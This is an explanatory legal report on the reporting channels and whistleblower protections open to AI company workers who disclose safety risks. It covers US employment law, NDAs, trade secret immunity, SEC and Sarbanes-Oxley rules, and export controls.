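# Existing reporting channels for disclosures about AI safety risks

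## What a reporting channel is and what counts as protection

A reporting channel is a person or body whose job is to receive disclosures about an organisation from people who work in or for it. Some channels are inside a company, such as a compliance office, an anonymous hotline or a board committee. Others are in government, such as a regulator's tip line or an inspector general. Someone who uses a reporting channel is usually called a whistleblower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that protect people, generally employees, from retaliation when they report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. Retaliation is any harm done to someone because they made a disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit.

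That definition assumes that somebody did something wrong. People who work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may learn of a serious danger that involves no fraud, false statement or breach of any rule. This report calls such a danger a lawful risk. Lawful risks arise because law tends to lag behind new technology, sometimes by years. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Its legality was unclear at first, and by the time courts had decided, new sites with slightly different technology had appeared and won their own early cases. The Supreme Court did not reverse those rulings until 2005. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an AI company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be a clear risk but violate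 no existing law.

A worker who wants to report such a risk needs a place to send the report, protection from retaliation, and a recipient with the power to act. In the United States, these often come separately. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared four of them in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, asks the public for tips about fraud and anticompetitive conduct. It can keep a tipster's identity confidential, but it has no statutory authority to protect them from retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency, by contrast, enforces the anti-retaliation provisions of more than 20 federal statutes, and its investigators handle complaints from workers whose original disclosure went to another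 agency. OSHA's findings have returned workers to their jobs with back pay, but those remedies don't address the danger the workers reported.

The part of a reporting channel that people most often overlook is the recipient's power to act. Anyone can write to a senator or a regulator about an alarming AI model, but if no statute lets the recipient demand documents, delay a release or impose a fine, the recipient can do little beyond passing the letter on or publicizing the concern. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, a checklist for congressional staff who draft such laws, calls for an independent fact finder, deadlines, a chance for the whistleblower to comment on the findings, and publication of the results. A channel that met all of these standards would still guarantee only an investigation.

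### The default in American law

In the United States, a private-sector employer can generally fire a worker who has no written contract "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all" (Muhl, 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*). Protection against retaliation is always an exception to this at-will rule, and no general federal exception exists for the private sector.

Congress has protected whistleblowers industry by industry, leaving a patchwork of laws, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. One statute covers railroad workers who report safety violations, another covers food processing workers, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employees generally, but only for workplace safety complaints. Tech workers have no statute of their own, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and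 Disparities in Whistleblower Law*. They can use the workplace safety law, or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, when the facts fit. The terms also differ between laws. A worker has 30 days to file a retaliation claim under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, while a federal employee has three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Some laws offer a jury trial and others only an administrative hearing.

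State law provides some of the missing protection. California's law matters most because most frontier developers are headquartered there. Its general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or within the company.

Wrongful-discharge doctrine, which judges developed case by case, supplements the statutes. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) lists three main exceptions to the at-will rule: public policy, implied contract, and an implied covenant of good faith. The public policy exception, the relevant one here, typically bars an employer from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety or law enforcement. States differ a great deal. An older economics paper, *The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, found that ten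 states recognised all three exceptions, while Florida, Georgia and Rhode Island had never altered the at-will rule. Those counts are out of date, but they give an idea of how much protection depends on where a person works.

A more serious problem with the doctrine is that nobody can rely on it in advance. LawAI points out that even a worker with a lawyer will struggle to predict how a particular court would apply it to the facts of their case. Someone fired for warning about a biological weapons risk could argue that the public policy against such weapons is about as clear as any public policy. A judge might well agree, but the worker wouldn't find out until some years after the dismissal.

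### Violation, danger and reasonable belief

Most of these protections share a violation requirement, meaning they cover a report only if the reporter reasonably believes that someone broke a law or regulation. Under the law for federal employees, which has the most developed case law, the reporter does not have to prove a violation or even be right about one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that a potential violation is enough if it is "real and immediate", since otherwise an employee would have to wait for the offence before reporting it. But the employee must still believe that some law is at stake, and a lawful risk gives no basis for that belief.

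The alternative is a danger standard, which protects a report of serious danger to the public whether or not anyone broke a rule. The usual wording comes from the same federal statute, which covers disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, asks how likely the harm is, when it might occur, and what its consequences would be. According to a federal appeals court, likelihood and timing bear on whether the danger is specific, and the nature of the harm bears on whether it is substantial.

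AI risks can be clearly substantial without being clearly specific. Help with a biological weapon is plainly a substantial danger, but an employer's lawyers would dispute whether it is specific, because nobody can say with much confidence how likely a user is to exploit the model in that way, or when. Bullock and Arnold, who want Congress to adopt the standard for AI workers, accept that it would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) are more optimistic in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, and note that courts have not required a catastrophe to happen before an employee may speak. Both readings seem partly right, because the standard sets a modest bar for severity but a meaningful one for likelihood. An employee who discloses a test result from a model with a release date has a much stronger claim to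 protection than one who reports a general worry about where the technology is heading.

Both kinds of rule usually require a reasonable belief, which may be mistaken but must be sincere and one that a person with the same knowledge could hold. The federal test is whether a disinterested observer, who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Mere disagreement with a policy does not count, so when managers have weighed a risk and decided to accept it, an employer will naturally describe the complaint as a difference of opinion. But the Congressional Research Service reports that, under a clarification that followed a 2012 amendment, a federal employee is still protected if they reasonably believe that the information shows a substantial and specific danger.

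Federal employees are also unusually free to choose whom they tell. A court held that the statute covered disclosures that a former chief of the US Park Police made to the *Washington Post*. The statute covers only government workers, so it does not protect an engineer at a private AI company. A few other laws have similar wording. Railroad workers may report hazardous safety or security conditions, and some states protect private employees who report dangers. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only such state, but LawAI quotes an Illinois statute that also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger".

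### Contracts, equity and trade secrets

A worker with a good claim to protection may still keep quiet because of an agreement they signed. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential company information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even based entirely on public facts.

OpenAI's exit agreements made both of these a public issue in May 2024. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024). Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance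 there, declined to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, with an exception for clauses that bound both sides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

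None of this changed the law that had let OpenAI write such terms. American courts give great weight to freedom of contract, so adults can sign away most rights unless the agreement violates an important public policy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even when the company would lose. GAO found that workers may not understand the laws that protect reports to federal authorities, and may not report because they fear the consequences. California has since restricted such agreements through SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since the start of 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes.

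Equity gives AI companies leverage over their staff that most employers lack. Shares make up much of the pay at many leading developers, and where those shares do not trade on a market, employees often depend on sales that the company arranges. A company can therefore do serious financial harm to a former employee, even though it can no longer fire them. It is uncertain whether losing equity counts as retaliation under an ordinary whistleblower statute, because a court might treat the value of private shares as speculative. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that protections mostly cover only the employment relationship, so an employer may still be able to sue a whistleblower for defamation.

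Trade secret law applies even to someone who signed no agreement. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Test results for an unreleased model could easily qualify. A worker who wrongly discloses a trade secret risks a civil suit and, less probably, prosecution. The federal theft offence, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, carries up to ten years in prison, but it requires an intent to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. That fits an engineer who sells model weights to a competitor much better than one who warns a regulator.

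The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an immunity for whistleblowers, at section 1833(b) of title 18. It frees an individual from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law, on these conditions:

- The disclosure goes, in confidence, to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
- The person makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

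The immunity separately covers documents that a person files under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. Someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same rights as employees. Any contract about confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer cannot collect exemplary damages or attorney fees from a worker who never received this notice.

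The second condition excludes reports about risks that break no law. A tester who confidentially sends a federal official evaluation results because the model is dangerous, without suspecting that anyone has broken the law, falls outside the main immunity. The word "solely" narrows the immunity further, since a worker with a serious safety concern and only a weak case that the law was broken arguably has two purposes. The branch for sealed filings has no such condition, but it helps only someone who already has a proceeding to file in. Journalists, outside safety organisations and foreign regulators are not on the list of recipients. The immunity applies to trade secret claims, so on its face it does not protect a worker against a claim for breaching an NDA.

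### The "Right to Warn" letter and the test case

In June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's first report, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, among them Hilton and Kokotajlo. The other six stayed anonymous, and four of those still worked at OpenAI. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They also made a claim about the law. Ordinary whistleblower protections, they wrote, are "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". (Lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers separately wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, about the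 company's NDAs.)

The letter asked companies for four commitments. They would not ban risk-related criticism or punish it through vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected. They would not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that, once an adequate internal and regulatory process existed, people should try it first. These commitments would be voluntary, so workers would depend on the company to keep them.

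Critics said the letter gave few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The newsletter acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Outsiders cannot tell whether the signatories had little to report or were not free to say more.

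The legal claim fairly describes the position of private-sector workers in most of the United States, but because of the exceptions already mentioned, it is not true everywhere or of everyone. Whether a law would protect someone depends on the facts, so it helps to compare how different laws would apply to the same facts.

In the test case, a safety tester finds that a model due for release gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The tester's managers know this and will release the model anyway. The company has followed its safety framework, the published document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks. The company has said nothing false and, as far as the tester knows, has broken no rules.

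Bullock and Arnold of LawAI use a similar example to show the gap in California's general statute. Their example involves cyberattacks, and the company also publicly misrepresents its test results. They still judge the illegality "highly uncertain", though they expect that a creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster. The test case omits the misrepresentation so that the tester has only a danger to report. A false statement to investors could fall under securities law, and a broken safety commitment could fall under other statutes, so the tester would then be reporting a violation.

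The tester could be any of four people. The first is an employee in San Francisco, who is subject to the law of California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. The second is a contractor in New York, who does the same work but may not count as an employee. The third is a researcher in London, whose employer may be American but whose rights depend largely on British law. The fourth is an engineer with a security clearance, who may know things it would be a crime to tell most people, and whose career could end if the clearance is lost.

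Each reporting channel then has to answer five questions.

1. Who may report? A law written for employees may leave out contractors, former staff and the unpaid outside researchers who test models for safety.
2. What may they report? For a lawful risk, the answer depends mainly on whether the law has a violation requirement or a danger standard.
3. To whom? Some laws protect a report to a manager, others only a report to a named agency, and very few a report to the press.
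4. With what protection? This includes the kinds of retaliation the law forbids, what a worker can recover and how quickly they must file, and whether an NDA can cancel the right.
5. What can the recipient do? At one end is an authority that can demand the test results and hold up the release. At the other is an inbox.

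## Securities law: the SEC and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Federal securities law offers private-sector whistleblowers more than most other areas of American law. It provides cash awards, two separate rights to sue over retaliation, and a regulator with a dedicated whistleblower office. But these all apply only to reports of violations, so someone who reports a dangerous AI model benefits only if the danger also involves a wrong to investors.

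The rights come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The two laws overlap, but they differ on whom a worker has to tell, and a worker who tells the wrong party can end up with no claim.

### Dodd-Frank: tips to the SEC

A person who suspects a securities violation can send a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a web form or on paper, and can stay anonymous if a lawyer files it. SEC staff then decide whether to investigate. If a case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency posts a notice, and the tipster has 90 days to claim an award.

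According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case receives between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. The percentage depends on how significant the information was and how much the person helped afterwards, and it can fall if they delayed unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. One whistleblower in fiscal 2025 explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but received no payment at the time of the award because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

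Anyone can claim an award, including a contractor or a foreign national, but protection from retaliation is narrower. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the company had fired a vice-president who reported suspected securities violations to senior management but never contacted the SEC. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. He also had no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley because he had missed the deadline for filing a complaint. The SEC has since required reports to be in writing to qualify for Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation.

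The SEC's rules encourage employees to report internally, but Dodd-Frank does not protect them from retaliation until they report to the SEC. The agency may increase a whistleblower's award for using the company's internal reporting system, and it treats a whistleblower who comes to it within 120 days of reporting internally as having reported on the earlier date. Employees who qualify for Dodd-Frank's protection can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and can recover double back pay.

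### Sarbanes-Oxley: reports inside the company

Unlike Dodd-Frank, Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report only within their company. It covers reports to a supervisor, someone at the company with authority to investigate, a federal agency, or a member of Congress, but not to the press. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 806 did not protect two Boeing auditors fired for taking their concerns to a Seattle newspaper.

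The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct violates one of the following:

- the federal laws against mail, wire, bank or securities fraud
- any rule or regulation of the SEC
- any federal law on fraud against shareholders

Sarbanes-Oxley's list of covered violations does not mention public safety. Nielsen v. AECOM (2014) is the most useful example for AI workers of how courts treat safety complaints brought as Sarbanes-Oxley claims. A fire safety engineer complained that a colleague had marked designs as reviewed when nobody had properly reviewed them. A federal appeals court in New York agreed that he needed only a reasonable belief in a violation, but ruled against him because he had not plausibly connected the lapse to shareholder fraud. An AI tester who writes to a manager about a dangerous model without mentioning investors risks the same result.

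Section 806 applies to companies whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file periodic reports with it, and to the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. It covers American staff of Google DeepMind, through its parent Alphabet, but not the staff of an ordinary private start-up. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The case concerned mutual funds, which are public but have almost no employees of their own, so nearly everyone who could notice a fraud works for the private firms that run them. The Court did not settle how broadly this protection applies to other contractors. A private AI developer that sells models to Microsoft or Amazon is a contractor in the ordinary sense, but lower courts have tended to read Lawson narrowly, so Section 806 may not protect its staff.

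A worker who does qualify has a fairly favourable burden of proof. Trevor Murray, a strategist at UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research, and the bank then dismissed him. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. He had to show that his complaint was a contributing factor in the dismissal, and UBS then had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. An appeals court still overturned his jury verdict in 2025, finding that the trial judge had described "contributing factor" too loosely.

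A worker has 180 days to file a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, a much shorter deadline than Dodd-Frank's. If the department has not ruled within 180 days of the filing, the worker may move the case to federal court. Employers cannot use an arbitration clause to keep a Sarbanes-Oxley claim out of court, but appeals courts have sent Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration.

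### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

These rights are of little use to workers who think a contract forbids them to speak. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, provides that "No person may take any action to impede" someone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The ban expressly includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication.

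In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened witnesses in internal investigations with discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC treated the wording alone as a violation, although it knew of nobody whom the form had silenced.

The rule applies to private companies because it covers any "person", and because the law against securities fraud includes private share sales. The SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos with fraud in 2018, although its shares had never traded on an exchange. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. Frontier developers have raised many billions of dollars from private investors, and some arrange for employees to sell shares,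 so there are many transactions in which they could mislead a buyer.

OpenAI's exit agreements had been public for about two months when the Washington Post reported, in July 2024, that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. Their letter to the chairman at the time, Gary Gensler, alleged four things about agreements that OpenAI had used for employment, severance and confidentiality:

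- The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to waive whistleblower awards.
- The agreements required staff to keep the agreements themselves confidential.

The letter asked the SEC to require OpenAI to produce every contract containing an NDA and to tell current and former staff that they were free to report. It also asked the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

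If the letter described the contracts accurately, the complaint was strong. The consent requirement closely resembles the one in the KBR form, and the waiver of awards resembles Monolith's. A year later, the SEC had announced no case against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency does not normally confirm or deny investigations, so outsiders can't tell whether it investigated and dropped the matter, settled it informally, or never took it up.

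Even a complete victory would have done little for someone whose concern was purely about safety. Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations. An employer can comply by exempting reports to the SEC from its NDA, and still enforce the NDA against an engineer who sends biological test results to a health agency. Workers also cannot sue under the rule, which only the SEC can enforce.

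### When a safety problem becomes a securities problem

In the test case as it stands, the company is about to release a dangerous model but has not deceived anyone. The tester can send the SEC a tip, but neither statute protects them unless they reasonably believe that the company may have violated securities law, and no facts in the case support that belief.

Whether an omission breaks securities law can depend on what the company has told investors. The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave something out. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), shareholders sued Macquarie, whose terminals stored large amounts of high-sulphur fuel oil, for not discussing an international rule that was about to cut demand for that fuel. The Supreme Court compared the difference between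 silence and a half-truth to the difference between a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake and telling them he had dessert. It ruled unanimously that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, even where another SEC rule required the company to speak.

The fact must also be material. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, restated the usual test in his answers to the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for the Record for Paul Atkins* (2025): a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would matter to a reasonable investor who is choosing how to vote or whether to invest. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked him about climate change. Atkins answered that a company must already disclose climate effects to the extent that they affect its financial performance, and that broader climate policy was a matter for Congress or other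 departments. By the same reasoning, a dangerous model matters to the SEC because of the lawsuits, bans or lost customers it might bring, and the people it might kill come into the analysis only indirectly. (Atkins's answer also makes the duty sound broader than it is. After Macquarie, a company that stays silent about a material fact has not necessarily broken any rule.)

Suppose the developer is about to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus says that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release and that no current model provides meaningful help. The tester's results show that the new model, which the company already counts among its current products, does provide meaningful help. The tester has good reason to believe that the company has misstated a material fact, particularly if the model is expected to bring in much of its revenue. Dodd-Frank would protect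 a written report to the SEC. If the company's securities are already registered, Sarbanes-Oxley would also protect an email to a manager. The trade secret immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law, would be available as well. The tester would do best to quote the sentence from the prospectus beside the contradictory result, so that nobody can later describe the report as a general safety complaint of the kind that failed in Nielsen.

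A company might instead say nothing about biological risk or its testing. If it is private and has made no related statement to its investors, the tester is in the same position as in the original test case, because under Macquarie, silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule. If the company has filed a prospectus, the law is less clear. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable when its registration statement omits a material fact that the rules required it to include, a contrast with Rule 10b-5 that the Court noted in Macquarie. SEC rules require companies to describe the material factors that make an investment risky, as well as known trends and uncertainties that are likely to affect their results. A tester could reasonably argue that these rules cover a serious chance that the company's model will cause a mass-casualty attack and subsequent litigation.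 The company would answer that the probability is low and the financial effect speculative, and few testers would want to risk their careers on the outcome.

Most real prospectuses probably fall between these two. Lawyers fill them with warnings that something "could" happen, which can mislead if it already has. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed because the company had described privacy and security failures as a mere possibility when, the shareholders alleged, it already knew of a serious bug in its Google+ social network. A developer has a similar problem if it warns that its models "could" help with weapons when its own tests show that one of them does.

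A tester's rights also depend on who they are. The employee in San Francisco can use both statutes if the company is registered. The contractor in New York can claim an award like anyone else. Under Lawson, they have a reasonable argument for Sarbanes-Oxley protection if an outside testing firm employs them, and a weaker one if they are self-employed. The researcher in London can also send a tip and collect an award, and the United Kingdom was among the largest foreign sources of tips in fiscal 2025. However, American appeals courts have held that the retaliation provisions of both statutes do not cover people who work abroad. The engineer with a security clearance has the same rights as other employees but may not include classified material in a tip.

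The SEC has substantial power over the company but almost none over the model. It can subpoena the test results, seek fines, bar executives from running public companies, and suspend a registration statement that contains a false claim. Any management would take seriously a delay to a share sale worth tens of billions of dollars. But the law addresses a misleading statement by requiring an accurate one. The company could amend its prospectus to disclose the test result in full and release the model on the same day, which would largely resolve the securities problem without making the model any safer.

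### What a share listing changes

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, according to Fortune, and was still amending its registration statement on November 10, so its shares were not yet registered. This affects whether section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers its staff, because the section applies only once a company has registered securities or a duty to file reports, which begins when the registration statement takes effect. The act's definition of "issuer" includes companies with a pending registration statement, but section 806 doesn't use that term.

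The best time to correct a false statement about safety is probably while the company is drafting and revising its prospectus, but section 806 doesn't yet protect a worker who raises the problem with a manager at that stage. Only a report to the SEC brings protection, through Dodd-Frank. The same is true for OpenAI's staff as long as the company has no registered shares.

Going public also gives workers many more company statements to check against the facts. A private developer can say little about its safety tests, and only to a few investors. A company registering shares for public sale must describe its material risks in a public document and is liable for material errors in it, even innocent ones. The statutory safe harbour that protects many forward-looking statements does not apply to an initial public offering.

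Anthropic's amended filing shows how far securities law can reach into safety work. The company told investors that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated research progress. It said it had based that judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Companies have usually published such assessments in safety reports, where an error might break no law. When the assessment appears in a registration statement, an employee whose measurements contradict the company's account of its evidence could have a securities complaint.

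Once a company's shares are listed, the board's audit committee must also run a confidential and anonymous channel for employees. The law only requires this channel to take complaints about accounting, internal controls and auditing, so a company may turn away someone with a biosecurity concern. Listing may also help because employees who can sell their vested shares on an exchange no longer depend on the company to arrange a sale, which removes some of the leverage that made OpenAI's exit terms so effective.

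A single dangerous model could easily be material to a company that sells little except AI models, but lawyers for Alphabet or Microsoft would argue that the same model is a small part of a very large business. Staff at the big technology companies may therefore have a weaker case on the same facts, even though their legal status is firmer.

### How the SEC programme performs

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year ending September 2025, around 12,000 of them from just two people. JD Supra's *SEC FY 2025 Enforcement Results Reveal Changing Priorities* gives a record total of 53,753, but that figure also includes ordinary complaints and referrals. About 11% of the whistleblower tips concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category that a false safety claim would most naturally fit. More than half concerned market manipulation or fraudulent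 offerings.

Few tips lead to an award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and issued final denials to 275. Many of the denials are probably weak evidence of how the agency treats good tips, since its common reasons for denial include that enforcement staff never received or never used the information. The drop in the amounts awarded is harder to dismiss. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* put the totals at $600 million in fiscal 2023 and $255 million in fiscal 2024.

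Fiscal 2026 began worse, with the SEC denying all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By the end of September, however, the agency had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, as Smoak (2026) reported in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. These awards do not support the conclusion of Jacobin's *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026) that the administration had effectively silenced the programme. Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency stingier than it used to be, but sees strong support for the programme.

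The SEC grants whistleblower awards after it wins a case, often years after the tip, so current enforcement is a better guide than past awards to what a new tipster can expect. In fiscal 2026, the SEC filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). In fiscal 2024, it reported 583 actions and $8.2 billion, although more than half of that money came from one case, against the cryptocurrency company Terraform Labs. The drop in large cases will probably reduce the number of awards in later years.

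Atkins's best-known comment on the programme, that it creates "perverse incentives", comes from his Senate testimony in 2011, when the programme was starting and long before he became chairman. He worried that frivolous tips would swamp the agency and that awards would draw employees away from internal compliance systems. He also called fear of retaliation an authentic concern, so Smoak's firm, then called Constantine Cannon, described the testimony as mixed. Two people sent 12,000 tips in a year, which suggests that the worry about frivolous tips had some basis.

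As chairman, Atkins has said less about the programme itself. Constantine Cannon's *In Their Own Words… SEC Chairman Paul Atkins on Protecting Whistleblowers* (2025) quotes a speech in which he said the agency must keep information that identifies whistleblowers confidential. His enforcement priorities probably matter more to an AI worker. Constantine Cannon's *SEC Chair Atkins Doubles Down on More Targeted SEC Enforcement Approach* (2025) describes an interview in which he promised to pursue people who lie to investors or steal from them, and to give companies notice and time to fix technical violations. A developer that knowingly lied about its test results would fit the first group, but the SEC might well just ask a developer that left a biological risk out of its prospectus to add it.

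## Export controls and sanctions reporting

Federal export control officials have come unusually close to treating a dangerous AI model as a problem in its own right. In January 2025, the Commerce Department justified a new rule partly on the ground that an AI model could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting help to make a biological weapon cheaply. The tester in the test case has found something very similar. But export law regulates where technology goes and who receives it, so a worker can report an unlicensed shipment or a forbidden customer, but not simply that a model is dangerous.

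### Chips, know-how and model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system of export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations list sensitive items and the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. Catch-all rules also require a licence for almost any item, listed or not, if it is going to certain buyers, many of them named on BIS's Entity List, or if the exporter knows it is meant for certain uses, such as making biological weapons.

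The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. Until recently, Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is an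 American company that qualifies for an exemption.

US law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. For example, if a company in California shows controlled chip-making technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen without a green card, that counts as an export to China. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the person's nationality, so colleagues on the same team may have different rights to see the same file.

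Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, briefly had their own export control. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad, with exceptions for low-risk destinations. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS reasoned that a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly, which is impossible with a chip. The rule exempted published weights and put no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface.

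Companies did not have to comply with the rule until May 15, 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The classification for weights stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it. The export control list no longer has an entry for model weights, but the catch-all rules still apply to unpublished weights. A developer needs a licence to send them to most companies on the Entity List, or to any recipient, in any country, that the developer knows will use them to make biological weapons.

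### Where a worker can send a tip

BIS takes tips about export violations through an online form and a telephone hotline. It pays nothing for them, and the Export Control Reform Act has no provision against retaliation. An engineer fired for reporting a chip-smuggling scheme to BIS therefore has no claim under the Act and would have to rely on state law. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) points to the general whistleblower statutes of California and New York as grounds for such a claim.

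The lack of protection is odd, because BIS depends heavily on outsiders to find violations. Lawfare, which covers national security law, describes how the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made chips for Huawei in breach of American rules. The violation emerged only after TechInsights, a research firm, found that one of Huawei's AI chips appeared to have come from TSMC's factories. TSMC then reported the matter to the US authorities, but by then millions of chips had reached China. BIS also reportedly hesitates to fine a company without evidence that the company knew about the violation, and insiders are the most likely to have that evidence, such as an email.

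If a tip is strong, BIS can fine the company, take away its right to export and refer the case for prosecution. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising, although the government has cut back on training and outreach to exporters.

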